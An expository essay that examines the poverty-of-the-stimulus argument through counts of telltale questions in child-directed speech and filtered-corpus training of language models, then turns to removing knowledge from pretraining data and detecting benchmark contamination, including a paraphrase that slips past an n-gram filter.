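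For the second problem, Legate and Yang chose the rule that English sentences need a subject. Italian speakers can leave the subject out, and children learning English often do too until they are about three, which is close to the age of the youngest children who asked Jabba questions (3 years 2 months). On one theory, children learn the English rule from sentences like "There is a dog in the garden", where "there" refers to nothing and only fills the subject position. Legate and Yang found 140 such sentences, or 1.2 percent, in a random sample of 11,214 adult sentences from CHILDES.

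Legate and Yang found some support for the 1.2 percent figure in other languages. Children learning German and Dutch master the rule that puts the verb second in a main clause at around the same age, and the decisive pattern for that rule also makes up about 1.2 percent of sentences. French children learn where to put the verb relative to "not" and to adverbs by about 18 months, and the decisive pattern there makes up 7 percent of sentences. Telltale questions are about 40 times rarer than the 1.2 percent benchmark, so Legate and Yang concluded that children can't be learning the rule for questions from them.

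### Shares of questions and shares of sentences

Legate and Yang give the rate of telltale questions in the Nina files as 0.068 percent and call it 40 times lower than 1.2 percent, but it is only about 18 times lower. The 0.068 percent is 14 telltale questions out of 20,651 questions, whereas the 1.2 percent yardstick is a share of all sentences. Dividing 14 by all 46,499 sentences gives 0.030 percent, which is 40 times lower than 1.2 percent, so their comparison is right but they printed the wrong percentage with it. Pullum quoted the two figures together in 2009 without remarking on the mismatch.

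| Adult speech | Decisive examples | Share of questions | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina, telltale questions | 14 | 0.068% | 0.030% |
| Adam, telltale questions | 4 | 0.045% | 0.020% |
| CHILDES sample, "there" sentences | 140 | | 1.2% |

Pullum and Scholz estimated that 1 percent of questions are telltale, but Legate and Yang made a similar slip and restated this as a share of all the sentences a child hears. If 30 percent of utterances are questions, 1 percent of questions is 0.3 percent of utterances. So even the estimate that Legate and Yang rejected as far too high is only a quarter of their yardstick.

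The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. As a share of questions, telltale questions are about 15 times more common in the *Wall Street Journal* than in Nina's files. But the newspaper has only about one question in every 1,900 words, while parents who talk the way Hart and Risley's did ask one about every 13 words. One percent of the newspaper's questions are telltale, or one per 190,000 words. If the sentences of the adults talking to Nina also averaged four words, she heard one telltale question per 13,000 words, a far higher rate than the newspaper's.

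### Objections to the yardstick

A reviewer of Legate and Yang's article wondered whether 1.2 percent might be more than children need. They answered that children would then have learned to use subjects sooner, as French children do with their verbs. This assumes that when children learn something depends mainly on how often they hear evidence for it. Yet Legate and Yang also point out that nearly every English sentence a child hears has a subject, and children still take three years to stop leaving subjects out. They see such mismatches as further signs of inborn preferences. But if a learner's preferences affect how much evidence a problem requires, the evidence for two problems solved at the same age needn't be equally common.

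Scholz and Pullum replied in the same issue of the journal with *Searching for arguments to support linguistic nativism*. Pullum repeated their main objection in his 2009 letter, which was that the yardstick depends on doubtful assumptions about how children learn to use subjects. It treats "there" sentences as the only evidence that English requires a subject. Legate and Yang took that idea from the linguist Nina Hyams, whose theory Pullum says rests on at least half a dozen false or very dubious assumptions. One is that every language either requires subjects or lets speakers omit them, but in colloquial Finnish and Estonian, speakers can omit them only under complicated conditions.

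The objection is serious because the English figure of 1.2 percent rests entirely on "there" sentences. It doesn't apply to the similar figure for German and Dutch, but that figure also depends on a theory about which sentences are decisive. If children also learn the subject rule from ordinary sentences with subjects, most of what they hear is decisive evidence and the English figure rises to nearly 100 percent, whereas it falls if they learn from something rarer than "there" sentences. Pullum mentions Danish as a possible test, because "there" sentences are twice as common in Danish as in English. If frequency matters as much as Legate and Yang suppose, Danish children should learn some parts of their grammar sooner. In 2009 he thought that nearly all of this work was still to be done.

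The ages are also only loosely matched. The youngest children in the experiment with Jabba were three years and two months old, and the younger half of the group still got most of their questions wrong. If children settle on the rule a year or more after that age, they have more time to hear examples, and a lower rate might be enough.

Pullum wrote his letter in response to the linguist Stephen Anderson, who had cited Legate and Yang's result with approval. In a reply printed below the letter, Anderson conceded that Legate and Yang may not have found the exact level of evidence that children need, but argued that there must be some such level. He reasoned that children hear plenty of false starts and ungrammatical sentences without being misled, so a kind of sentence has to reach a certain prominence before a learner should rely on it. He is right that a learner who hears mistakes shouldn't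 trust a single example. But his argument doesn't establish whether the level is 1 percent of sentences or a hundredth of that, and the dispute can't be settled without knowing which.

Anderson also said that he didn't strictly need the argument. He was willing to assume that a sophisticated statistical learner could discover structure-dependent rules with little or no evidence from telltale questions. He gave more weight to the fact that all known languages have such rules, which suggested to him that children never consider any other kind.

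### What a count of zero allows

Legate and Yang found no telltale yes/no questions in the 66,871 adult sentences of the Nina and Adam files combined, but the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose that such questions make up a share *p* of all sentences, and that each sentence in the sample is an independent draw. The chance of finding none in *n* sentences is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. So at 95 percent confidence, finding none rules out only rates above about 3/*n*.

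With 66,871 sentences, 3/*n* is 0.0045 percent, or about 45 in a million. At that rate, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances by age 3 would hear about 110 telltale yes/no questions. The count is compatible with any number from zero to about 110.

The true limit is higher, because sentences in a conversation are not independent. Someone looking for lost toys may ask "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" and then "Where's the other doll that goes in there?" Nina's 14 telltale questions came from only 10 of the 56 files, and 4 came from one session. If the files were the same length, the count would vary between files about 1.8 times as much as it would if the questions were scattered at random. If yes/no questions cluster to the same degree, the 66,871 sentences carry as much information as about 37,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 80 in a million.

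Sentences from the same family also tend to be alike, and this sample has only two families. If one family in four regularly used telltale yes/no questions, a random sample of two families would miss them more than half the time. More recordings of Nina and Adam would not fix this. Differences between families matter to both sides, because an average can hide children who hear almost no such questions. Dupre points out in *Innateness and Language* (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*) that the nativist argument can be made separately for each child, so it would succeed if even one child learned the rule without adequate evidence.

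MacWhinney reports that John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman searched CHILDES and found one telltale yes/no question in about 3 million utterances. At that rate, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances by age 3 would hear about one. Sampson found none in 4.2 million words, and he concedes that a child might well reach kindergarten without hearing such a question in conversation. So Chomsky was close to right about yes/no questions and young children. But MacWhinney also says that CHILDES contains hundreds of telltale questions beginning with words like "where" and "which". Most have the form "Where is the dog that you like?", with no audible auxiliary in the relative clause.

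Sampson doubts that the missing yes/no questions are a gap in the evidence, because speakers may simply avoid them. In 80,500 words of conversation with full grammatical annotation, he found only 44 statements in which a subject containing a clause came before the verb, and most of those followed a few set patterns, such as "all you can do is ...". To ask about the boy and Mickey Mouse, people would more naturally say "Is he happy, the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse?" The missing form of question is normal in writing, and Sampson suggests that English speakers learn it from written examples as they learn to read and write.

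The children who questioned Jabba are evidence against this suggestion, because they were between three and five and formed 101 such questions correctly. Sampson thinks something in the experiment must have steered them away from their natural phrasing. The experimenter's request already contained the long phrase, and MacWhinney thinks this encouraged the children to repeat it as a chunk. They may also have heard telltale questions in bedtime stories, which a corpus of conversation would largely miss.

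The limit of 3/*n* also applies to training data, where the totals are much larger. If an auditor checks a random million documents out of a billion and finds no copy of a test question, the rest could still contain 3,000 copies.

### A count from a different kind of corpus

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) report a rate about seven times Nina's in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. (This is Xiulin Yang, not the Charles Yang who worked with Legate.) They built PoSH-Bench, a set of training texts and grammar tests for language models. To make a version of the texts without telltale questions, they used a filter that removed 0.22 percent of the sentences.

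Much of the difference probably comes from the corpus. Of its 100 million words, only 9 million are speech to children from CHILDES. Another 29 million are film and television subtitles and adult conversation. The remaining 62 million are written text: old books from Project Gutenberg, simplified Wikipedia articles and AI-generated short stories. Sampson's examples suggest that telltale questions are more common in writing.

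The filter also removes sentences that aren't telltale. It uses a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, to remove anything that looks like a question and has a subject somewhere before a relative clause. It would therefore remove "Did you see the dog that barked?", even though the relative clause belongs to the object and both rules for forming questions give the same result. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the filter too broad because a leftover telltale question would have spoiled their experiment, while losing some harmless sentences would not.

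They then checked the filtered text for telltale questions they had missed. About 11,000 of its 1.5 million sentences had a question mark and at least two auxiliaries. They read 1,000 of these and found none. By the 3/*n* rule, as many as 33 or so could remain among the 11,000, which is still very few. But they don't report how many of the removed sentences were actually telltale questions, so 0.22 percent is best read as an upper limit for this corpus.

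The same caution applies to their figure of 0.067 percent for reflexives, words such as "herself". Sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself" are decisive because they show that the reflexive refers to someone within its own clause. But the filter removed every sentence in which a reflexive followed at least two nouns or pronouns, including sentences like "In the morning I washed myself", where "myself" can only mean the speaker. A check of 1,000 remaining sentences with reflexives found 6 that the filter should have removed, which suggests that about 30 were left in the whole text.

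Researchers could now do a better count using only speech to children. *UD-English-CHILDES* (Yang, Ju and colleagues, 2025) provides 48,183 utterances from conversations with 11 children, with hand-corrected grammatical analyses, and almost 1.2 million more analyzed only by a parser. In parents' speech, the parser links a word to the correct word, with the correct grammatical label, 86 percent of the time. That is accurate enough for common constructions, but a person would need to check any count of telltale questions. If 3 utterances in 10,000 are telltale, a search that wrongly flags 1 in 500 ordinary utterances will return about 20 false hits for every 3 real ones.

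### Hearing an example and learning from it

Even a perfect count of the telltale questions children hear wouldn't show whether they hear enough to learn from, and both sides have moved too quickly from the count to a conclusion about learning. Pullum and Scholz asked whether 750 examples would really be too few, and left it to the nativists to answer. Legate and Yang gave a rate, but learning depends on the number of examples a child hears. At Nina's rate, a child who hears 750,000 questions by age 3 hears about 510 telltale ones, or about 180 if only those with a second audible auxiliary count. The same child hears about 30,000 "there" sentences. The fact that children take three years and 30,000 examples to learn one rule doesn't show that they couldn't learn another from a few hundred.

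Sampson compares this with vocabulary. People often start using a new word after hearing it once or a handful of times, and he has seen no argument that a grammatical construction should require far more. A learner choosing only between the two rules, who never misheard anything, could reject the first-auxiliary rule after one clear telltale question. But real children hear other people's mistakes and may be considering more than two rules, and a two-year-old may not follow a question as long as "Where are the toys that Mrs. Wood told you you could bring home?" Dupre notes that children must be able to attend to the available evidence and process it well enough to extract what it shows.

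A low count also doesn't show that children can't learn the rule from what they hear. In *Irrational Nativist Exuberance*, Scholz and Pullum call it a mistake to assume that only the presence or absence of particular sentences matters as evidence. If children learn the rule from indirect evidence, they could learn it without ever hearing the telltale questions. Counting can't settle whether they do, because it doesn't change what the child hears. Someone would have to remove the telltale questions from a learner's input and test whether it still learned the rule.

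## Removing the direct examples and training again

In one early test of this kind, no examples had to be removed because the transcripts happened to contain no yes/no questions of the kind being tested. In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005), Reali and Christiansen trained a bigram model on 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children between 13 and 21 months old. A bigram model records only how common each word is and how often it follows each other word, so it can't represent a subject or a clause. They then tested the model on 100 minimal pairs, each a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differed in a single respect, such as "Is the lady who is there eating?" and "Is the lady who there is eating?" The model rated the grammatical sentence as more probable in 96 pairs.

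Reali and Christiansen concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to distinguish the right form of question from the wrong one. If a learner this simple could find that evidence, a child presumably could too.

### Where the 96 percent came from

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment on the same recordings and got 87 percent. They then worked out which word pairs had decided each choice. For example, "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" share most of their word pairs, which cancel out and leave three in each sentence. The table gives the model's probabilities for those six pairs, multiplied by 100,000.

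| Sentence | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 |

Multiplying across each row gives the grammatical sentence about 19 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. The 0.04s and 0.03s cancel, so the whole advantage is the ratio of 134.84 to 7.18, which is this high because "who is" appears often in the training data.

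Every grammatical test sentence contained "who is" or "that is" at this point, and these two word pairs accounted for 80 of the 87 correct choices. The training text contained "who is" 12 times and "that is" 23 times, but never in a relative clause. The adults said things like "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose." The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words for questions, pointing and relative clauses.

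Kam and colleagues then removed the accidental overlap between relative pronouns and other words by relabeling the pronouns "who-rel" and "that-rel". This imitated languages such as Finnish, in which relative pronouns look like no other word. The model now chose correctly in 18 percent of pairs, chose wrongly in 36 percent, and rated the rest as ties. It was right 49 percent of the time on English questions with "do" and 32.5 percent of the time on a similar test in Dutch.

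A child could use the same accidental cue, so the original result shows one way to get these particular questions right. But a learner that had the main-clause rule would also have handled "do" correctly.

### How to run a removal experiment

Researchers now have much better learners than bigram models, and they delete the direct evidence on purpose. A removal experiment usually goes like this:

1. Decide which sentences count as direct evidence and write a filter that finds them.
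2. Read a sample of what the filter leaves behind, to estimate how many it missed.
3. Delete what the filter catches, and add other text so that the filtered and unfiltered versions are the same size.
4. Train new models from scratch on each version, several times, with different random starting values (called seeds).
5. Test all the models on minimal pairs that appear in neither version.

Without the third step, a model might do worse simply because it was trained on less text. Several seeds are necessary because two models trained on the same text can differ a lot. In one condition of Yang and colleagues' PoSH-Bench, the scores of three such models had a standard deviation of nearly 14 percentage points.

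Patil, Jumelet and colleagues named this method filtered corpus training in a 2024 paper, *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They made versions of a text corpus with different grammatical constructions filtered out, covering a wide range of constructions. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and an LSTM, an older kind that reads a text one word at a time, on each version. The transformers were better at predicting text in general, but both kinds did about equally well on minimal pairs for the missing constructions, and surprisingly well given what the filters had removed. However, the corpus was written for adults, and many of the filtered constructions play no part in the argument about children.

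### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", with "a" in front of a plural. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) used a filter to find 2,448 examples of this construction in a corpus of 100 million words, or about 1 utterance in 5,000. To check the filter, they ran a much looser search and read the results by hand. In the final sample, the filter had caught 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed contained a typo.

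The researchers deleted the examples of constructions like "a beautiful five days", replaced the lost text with more from the rest of the corpus, and trained three models. They tested the models on 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. A model had to score each sentence above four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". They adjusted the scores for how common the individual words are. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 percent of the items, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47 percent. Simple models that count runs of two or four words passed none.

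Misra and Mahowald give chance performance as 6.25 percent, which is one half to the fourth power. This treats the four comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same good sentence. A model that scored the five versions at random would rank the good one highest one time in five, so 20 percent is a fairer figure. The filtered models still score far above that.

Two further checks make the result more convincing. Misra and Mahowald replaced the 2,448 examples with scrambled ones, such as "five beautiful a days", and trained models on the altered text. These models passed about 43 percent of the tests for the real construction, which they had never seen, but only 37 percent of the tests for the scrambled one they were trained on. So something in the rest of English helps models learn "a beautiful five days" but not the scrambled version. In the second check, they scrambled only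 300 of the examples, to imitate a filter that had missed that many, and the scores hardly changed. A few overlooked examples are therefore unlikely to explain the 47 percent.

To find out what the models had learned from, Misra and Mahowald deleted other constructions as well. When they removed phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", in which a plural amount is treated as a single thing, the models assigned the unseen construction a considerably lower probability. Deleting a much larger amount of text at random lowered the probability less. Deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect, although they look more like the unseen construction.

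Part of the models' knowledge was more superficial. In the corpus, "a" or "an" comes before an adjective about 15 times as often as before a number, which by itself favors "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". Evening out these frequencies also lowered the models' scores, and it affected a model that only counts four-word sequences.

### Four kinds of sentence at a child's scale

"A beautiful five days" is a curiosity that few nativists had built an argument on. PoSH-Bench applies the removal experiment to constructions they do argue about, using amounts of text that a child might plausibly hear. Yang and colleagues prepared corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, to match low, middle and high estimates of what a child has heard by age five, and one of 100 million words for early adolescence. The tests cover four phenomena:

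| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself | The boy said the girl likes himself |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

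An island is a part of a sentence that a question word can't move out of, such as "after seeing Jack". Binding is about which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. The last example depends on who is laughing. "Who do you want to laugh?" is a normal question about which person should laugh, but in that sense English speakers don't shorten "want to" to "wanna".

The four phenomena cover nine sentence types, with 500 minimal pairs for each. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher average probability per token, so guessing would score 50 percent. Yang and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four. They trained every network with three seeds.

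The filtered corpora exist only up to 50 million words. The filter removed direct evidence only for questions and binding, so only those scores come from a removal experiment in the strict sense. For islands and "wanna", Yang and colleagues identified no sentences to remove. In those cases, a child has to learn that certain sentences are impossible, and hearing correct sentences doesn't show that directly.

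| Percent correct | Transformer, 10M words, filtered | 5-gram, 10M words, filtered | Transformer, 10M words, unfiltered | Transformer, 100M words, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 58.3 | 67.9 | 81.5 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 60.7 | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 45.3 | 53.4 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 77.4 | 64.9 | 92.1 |

All four scores in the first column are statistically significantly above chance. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone.

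### Above chance without a rule

A score can be reliably above 50 percent and still very low. Suppose a model can correctly answer a share *k* of the pairs and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the accuracy minus 1. By this measure, the transformer trained on 10 million filtered words can correctly answer about 11 percent of the question pairs and 6 percent of the binding pairs. A model that had learned the main-clause rule and could apply it would score far higher.

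The 5-gram model does better than the transformer on questions and almost as well on "wanna". It cannot have learned the main-clause rule, because in "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" six words separate "did" from "will", too many for both to fit in its five-word window. It must be choosing by how familiar short stretches of the sentence are, much as the bigram model chose by "who is". Since these local cues are enough for 60.7 percent, the transformer's 55.7 percent is no evidence that it used anything more. The 5-gram model also stays ahead on questions in the filtered corpora of 30 and 50 million words. On binding, it falls below chance, while the transformer reaches 65.1 percent with 50 million filtered words. The binding result is better evidence of learning from structure, because the local cues seem to favor the wrong answer.

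Small changes in the training text can also shift these scores for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. Trained on 50 million filtered words, the 5-gram model got 74.6 percent of the "wanna" pairs right. When the direct examples for questions and binding were put back, it got 5.8 percent. The test sentences come from templates, so hundreds of them share the same few words, and a change in a few counts can flip the model's answers on all of them at once. The statistical tests treat each pair as independent evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

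Scores also vary widely within the averages. The transformer's 68.2 percent on islands combines 93.7 percent on one type of sentence with 37.4 percent on another. The easier type has pairs like "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "What did the girl see whether he likes?" A model could pick the right sentence without having learned anything about islands, because the two differ only in "that" and "whether", and "that" is much more common. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed on this type of island under a stricter test.

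*Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) gives an even clearer example of models scoring above chance without any relevant knowledge. One test measured whether a model knows that "let alone" needs a negative word, such as "won't" in "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid". Guessing would score 25 percent. Scivetti and colleagues deleted every sentence containing "let" or "alone" from a corpus and trained models on the rest. These models had never seen either word, but they still scored 62.9 percent. The test compares "let alone" with "and", and the researchers suspect that the models had just learned that "and" is slightly unusual after a negative.

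The same models scored 0 and 7.7 percent on two other tests of form, so testing several properties of a construction exposed the problem. Using "and" as a comparison is also a good idea in general, even though it didn't work here. A similar control for "wanna" would compare "Who do you want to laugh?" with "When do you want to laugh?" If a model scores the first as low as "Who do you wanna laugh?", it has learned that "who" and "laugh" seldom go together rather than anything about "wanna".

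### Putting the direct examples back

Yang and colleagues found that removing the telltale questions from the training text had no consistent effect on scores, so the models didn't seem to need these direct examples. With 10 million words of training text, transformers scored 55.7 percent on questions when trained without the direct examples and 55.0 percent when trained with them. With 50 million words, the scores were 53.8 and 54.1 percent. Their statistical analysis suggests that filtering slightly improved transformers' performance on questions, perhaps because the deleted sentences were complicated and the remaining text was easier to learn from.

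The unfiltered PoSH-Bench models could barely apply the main-clause rule, so the filtering result isn't evidence that models can learn it without telltale questions. But Misra and Mahowald's models had an ability that filtering could have removed, and they kept most of it. The PoSH-Bench result does count against the idea that a small number of telltale questions is enough for a learner of this type, because the unfiltered models saw them at about the natural rate and didn't benefit.

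More text alone didn't help with questions either, since the score was 51.9 percent at 100 million words. GPT-2, a 2019 model with a similar design but 40 gigabytes of training text, scored 78.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored above 96 percent on all three types of question. A removal experiment would be much more informative on a model that scores this well, because its score has room to fall. But it would require filtering and retraining on far more text than a child ever hears, so a success would be weak evidence about children.

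Children seem to learn most of these things from less data. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5 percent at about four to 89.4 percent at about six. The transformers reached only 73.1 percent with 100 million words, which is more than a six-year-old has heard. On questions, the younger half of the children who talked to Jabba got 38 percent right and the older half got 80 percent. A model got 55.7 percent, but it only had to choose between two questions, while the children had to produce a whole one. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the scores directly, but the difference in tasks doesn't as easily explain why children and models improve at different rates.

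Yang and colleagues also tried giving small transformers some of the inductive biases that might explain the children's advantage. They trained one group on strings of nested brackets before any English, and pushed another to attend to words close together in the sentence's grammatical tree. A third began with a poor memory for distant words, which improved during training. The grammatical tree helped most on broad tests of English grammar, and helped with questions and binding but not with islands. No single change consistently improved performance on all four phenomena, so the experiments didn't identify one inborn preference that could cover them all.

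### Harder sentences

Linguists who defend the poverty of the stimulus argument also object that the tests are too easy. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, were answering an earlier study by Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, which had concluded that language models learn about islands from text. Lan and colleagues accept that models do well on simple cases. But the full pattern has exceptions, and those are the cases that linguists usually build the argument on. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical, because "who" has moved out of an island, the subject "John's talking to". Yet if "you" is left out, the sentence becomes acceptable: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon." (John is talking to someone, and this will annoy that same person.)

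Lan and colleagues tested seven models, whose training data ranged from about 10 months of a child's experience to many lifetimes. All seven preferred the ungrammatical one of these two sentences. Across thousands of similar pairs, GPT-3 did best, with 40.9 percent correct, and no other model exceeded about 18 percent. So a model can pass simple island tests like those in PoSH-Bench and still lack adults' knowledge.

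A failure could mean that the text contains too little evidence or that the model is a poor learner. To find out which, Lan and colleagues added examples instead of removing them. They put 200 sentences, some with this construction and some with a related one, into the Wikipedia text that one transformer had trained on, and trained it again. Accuracy on the sentences about annoying people rose from 14.4 to 65.5 percent on a lenient measure, which requires only that "who" shift the model's preference in the right direction. They conclude that the model could learn and that the original text had contained too little evidence.

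The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Lan and colleagues ran the experiment with only one seed, and the added sentences began like the test sentences, with words such as "I know who John". When choosing directly between the two versions, the retrained model was still right only 5.3 percent of the time, up from 1.3. It may learn this construction poorly even when its training data includes examples. For the related construction, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", the direct score rose more, from 13.7 to 35.8 percent, but remained below chance. Lan and colleagues call their support for the nativist argument tentative and add that the original text might contain other useful evidence that this model couldn't use.

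### What a filter misses

If the filter in a removal experiment misses some direct examples, a model may learn from them and only seem to generalize. If it removes too much and takes out the indirect evidence as well, a model that could have generalized will fail.

Both problems are common in practice. *Under the Influence* (2026) tried two filters before deleting every sentence that contained the words in question. One filter searched for the dictionary forms of words like "herself" and missed many examples. The other used a parser to find words such as "any" and "ever" in negative sentences, and it got worse as the distance between the negative and the word grew. Deleting every sentence with these words prevents leaks, but it changes the experiment. When Scivetti and colleagues deleted only "let alone" and similar phrases, such as "much less", their models still scored between 92 and 98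 percent on tests of the form of "let alone". When they deleted every "let" and every "alone", the models lost most of that ability, apparently because the ordinary uses of the two words had been part of the indirect evidence.

A careful check can find examples that a filter missed, but not a kind of evidence that nobody thought of. Yang and colleagues' filter leaves in the disputed questions that follow an "if" clause, so anyone who agrees with Pullum and Scholz about these questions will say that the filtered corpus still contains direct evidence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sentences they classed as indirect evidence may have given the models important cues.

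A removal experiment can show that a model learned something without the sentences its filter removed, so the result depends on how the filter defines a direct example. Misra and Mahowald also guessed which other sentences had helped and deleted those, but they had to come up with each guess themselves. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a 2026 study, uses influence functions to search for such sentences.

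Removing the direct examples is harder for capabilities like programming or mathematics, because semantic duplicates are even harder to filter out than the near-copies that Liu and colleagues' filter missed.

### Rules and facts

Grammatical constructions resemble each other, which helps models generalize. Many facts don't follow from anything else in the training data, so deleting their sources should do much more to keep a model from learning them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and training models with several billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the missing knowledge, while their general abilities hardly suffered. They also resisted relearning it during a good deal of later training on the kind of text that had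 been removed. But they could use the information when it was in the prompt, so filtering had removed the knowledge without removing the ability to reason with it.

Scivetti and colleagues found a similar split within a single construction, "let alone." Their models learned its form but not its meaning. "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier, but even models trained on the full corpus showed no sign of having learned this. GPT-4.1, trained on vastly more data, got 94 percent of such items right. Because the small models never learned the meaning, removing direct examples couldn't show whether learning it depends on them.

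Some facts do follow from other facts, however. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could reconstruct a censored fact from hints scattered over many training documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No document named the city. The model could later identify it as Paris, with no distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated hidden facts. The hints were also unusually convenient, because they shared one format and had a round of training dedicated to them. In a real pretraining corpus, hints would be rarer and mixed with unrelated text.

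In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts, with each fact in a separate document. For instance, one document named a person's spouse and another gave the city where that spouse was born. The models couldn't combine the two facts to name the spouse's birthplace if they had to answer immediately, but they often could if they were allowed to write out the steps. So whether a model can recover a fact deleted from its training data depends partly on how much reasoning it can do before answering.

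To remove a piece of knowledge, a developer therefore has to consider what the remaining text implies as well as what it states. If a laboratory measurement appears in only three papers, removing them will probably keep the model from learning it. But the model can still infer a city's location if the text gives enough distances to other cities, and it may learn a grammatical construction even without any examples of it. Values and habits of behavior could fall anywhere between these cases, which is why some researchers have begun filtering text about AI out of pretraining data.

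## Searching training data for test questions

Most developers also filter their training data to keep test questions out of it. They have the data, so they can search it for each question, but they have to decide what counts as a match. Until recently, nearly all of them counted a match only when a question and the training data shared a run of words.

### Matching runs of words

The best-known rule comes from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI treated a passage as contaminated if it shared 13 consecutive words with a test question, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. They cut out the shared words and about 200 characters around them. If this broke a document into more than 10 pieces, they deleted the whole document. They ignored any 13-word run that appeared in more than 10 documents, because most of these were well-known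 phrases or legal boilerplate.

The team later found that a bug had made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so they dropped the worst-affected benchmarks. In the rest, they labeled a question dirty if it shared a run of words with the training data (usually 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark) and clean otherwise. They then compared the model's score on the clean questions with its overall score.

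On DROP, a reading test, about 93 percent of the questions were dirty, and the score fell from 36.5 overall to 29.5 on the clean ones. This drop is weak evidence of memorization, because the matching documents contained only the passages that the questions are about, which the test supplies anyway, and none of the questions or answers. Brown and colleagues think the few clean questions were of a slightly different kind. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 got 89.9 percent of the dirty questions right and 79.3 percent of the clean ones. Memorization could explain this gap, but the dirty questions may also have been easier.

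Developers have since varied the rule. OpenAI's GPT-4 team looked for any 50-character string that a question shared with the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for exact search in very large text collections, classifies questions by the share of their 50-character strings that occur in the data. A question is clean below 20 percent, suspicious from 20 percent up to 80, and dirty at 80 percent or more. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for runs of only 8 words that gives rare runs more weight and requires a closer match for short questions. Spiesberger and colleagues collected the published methods of seven developers and found only one mention of searching by meaning, in Google's report on Gemini 2.5, which gives no details.

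Short runs of matching text also produce false matches. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Shuo Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give the example of two different group theory questions that match because both offer the same four answers, from "True, True" to "False, True". *MidTool* (2026), which describes training data for teaching models to use software tools, reports a search that flagged fewer than 20 passages, all of them generic documentation.

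### Copies that made no difference

Even a true match shows only that the model had a chance to learn the answer. To find out whether contamination had raised scores, the developers of Olmo 3 ran one stage of midtraining with the contaminated text and again without it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that contamination substantially raised scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD and on a set of math problems. The contaminated text also included all of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, but the model did better on GSM8K when trained without the leaked copies. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test questions.

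The higher DROP score is also ambiguous. Much of the contamination came from Flan, a collection of exercises made by putting benchmark questions into templates. The Olmo filter removed over 60,000 of DROP's practice questions along with the test questions. The contaminated model may therefore have memorized answers or had more practice at that type of question.

Olmo 3 trained on about half of the ZebraLogic benchmark's puzzles during reinforcement learning, yet the finished model solved only 32.9 percent of the benchmark. That was up from 28.4 percent before that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles probably account for the rise. Reinforcement learning doesn't show the model a worked answer, so the model may learn little from a puzzle it fails on every attempt.

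### A paraphrase that passes the filter

GSM8K has a question about a woman who sells duck eggs. Yang, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to reword questions like this one until a search for 10 shared words no longer found a match.

| Test question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. | Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day. |
| She eats three for breakfast every morning ... | She consumes three of them for her morning meal ... |
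| ... bakes muffins for her friends every day with four. | ... uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily. |

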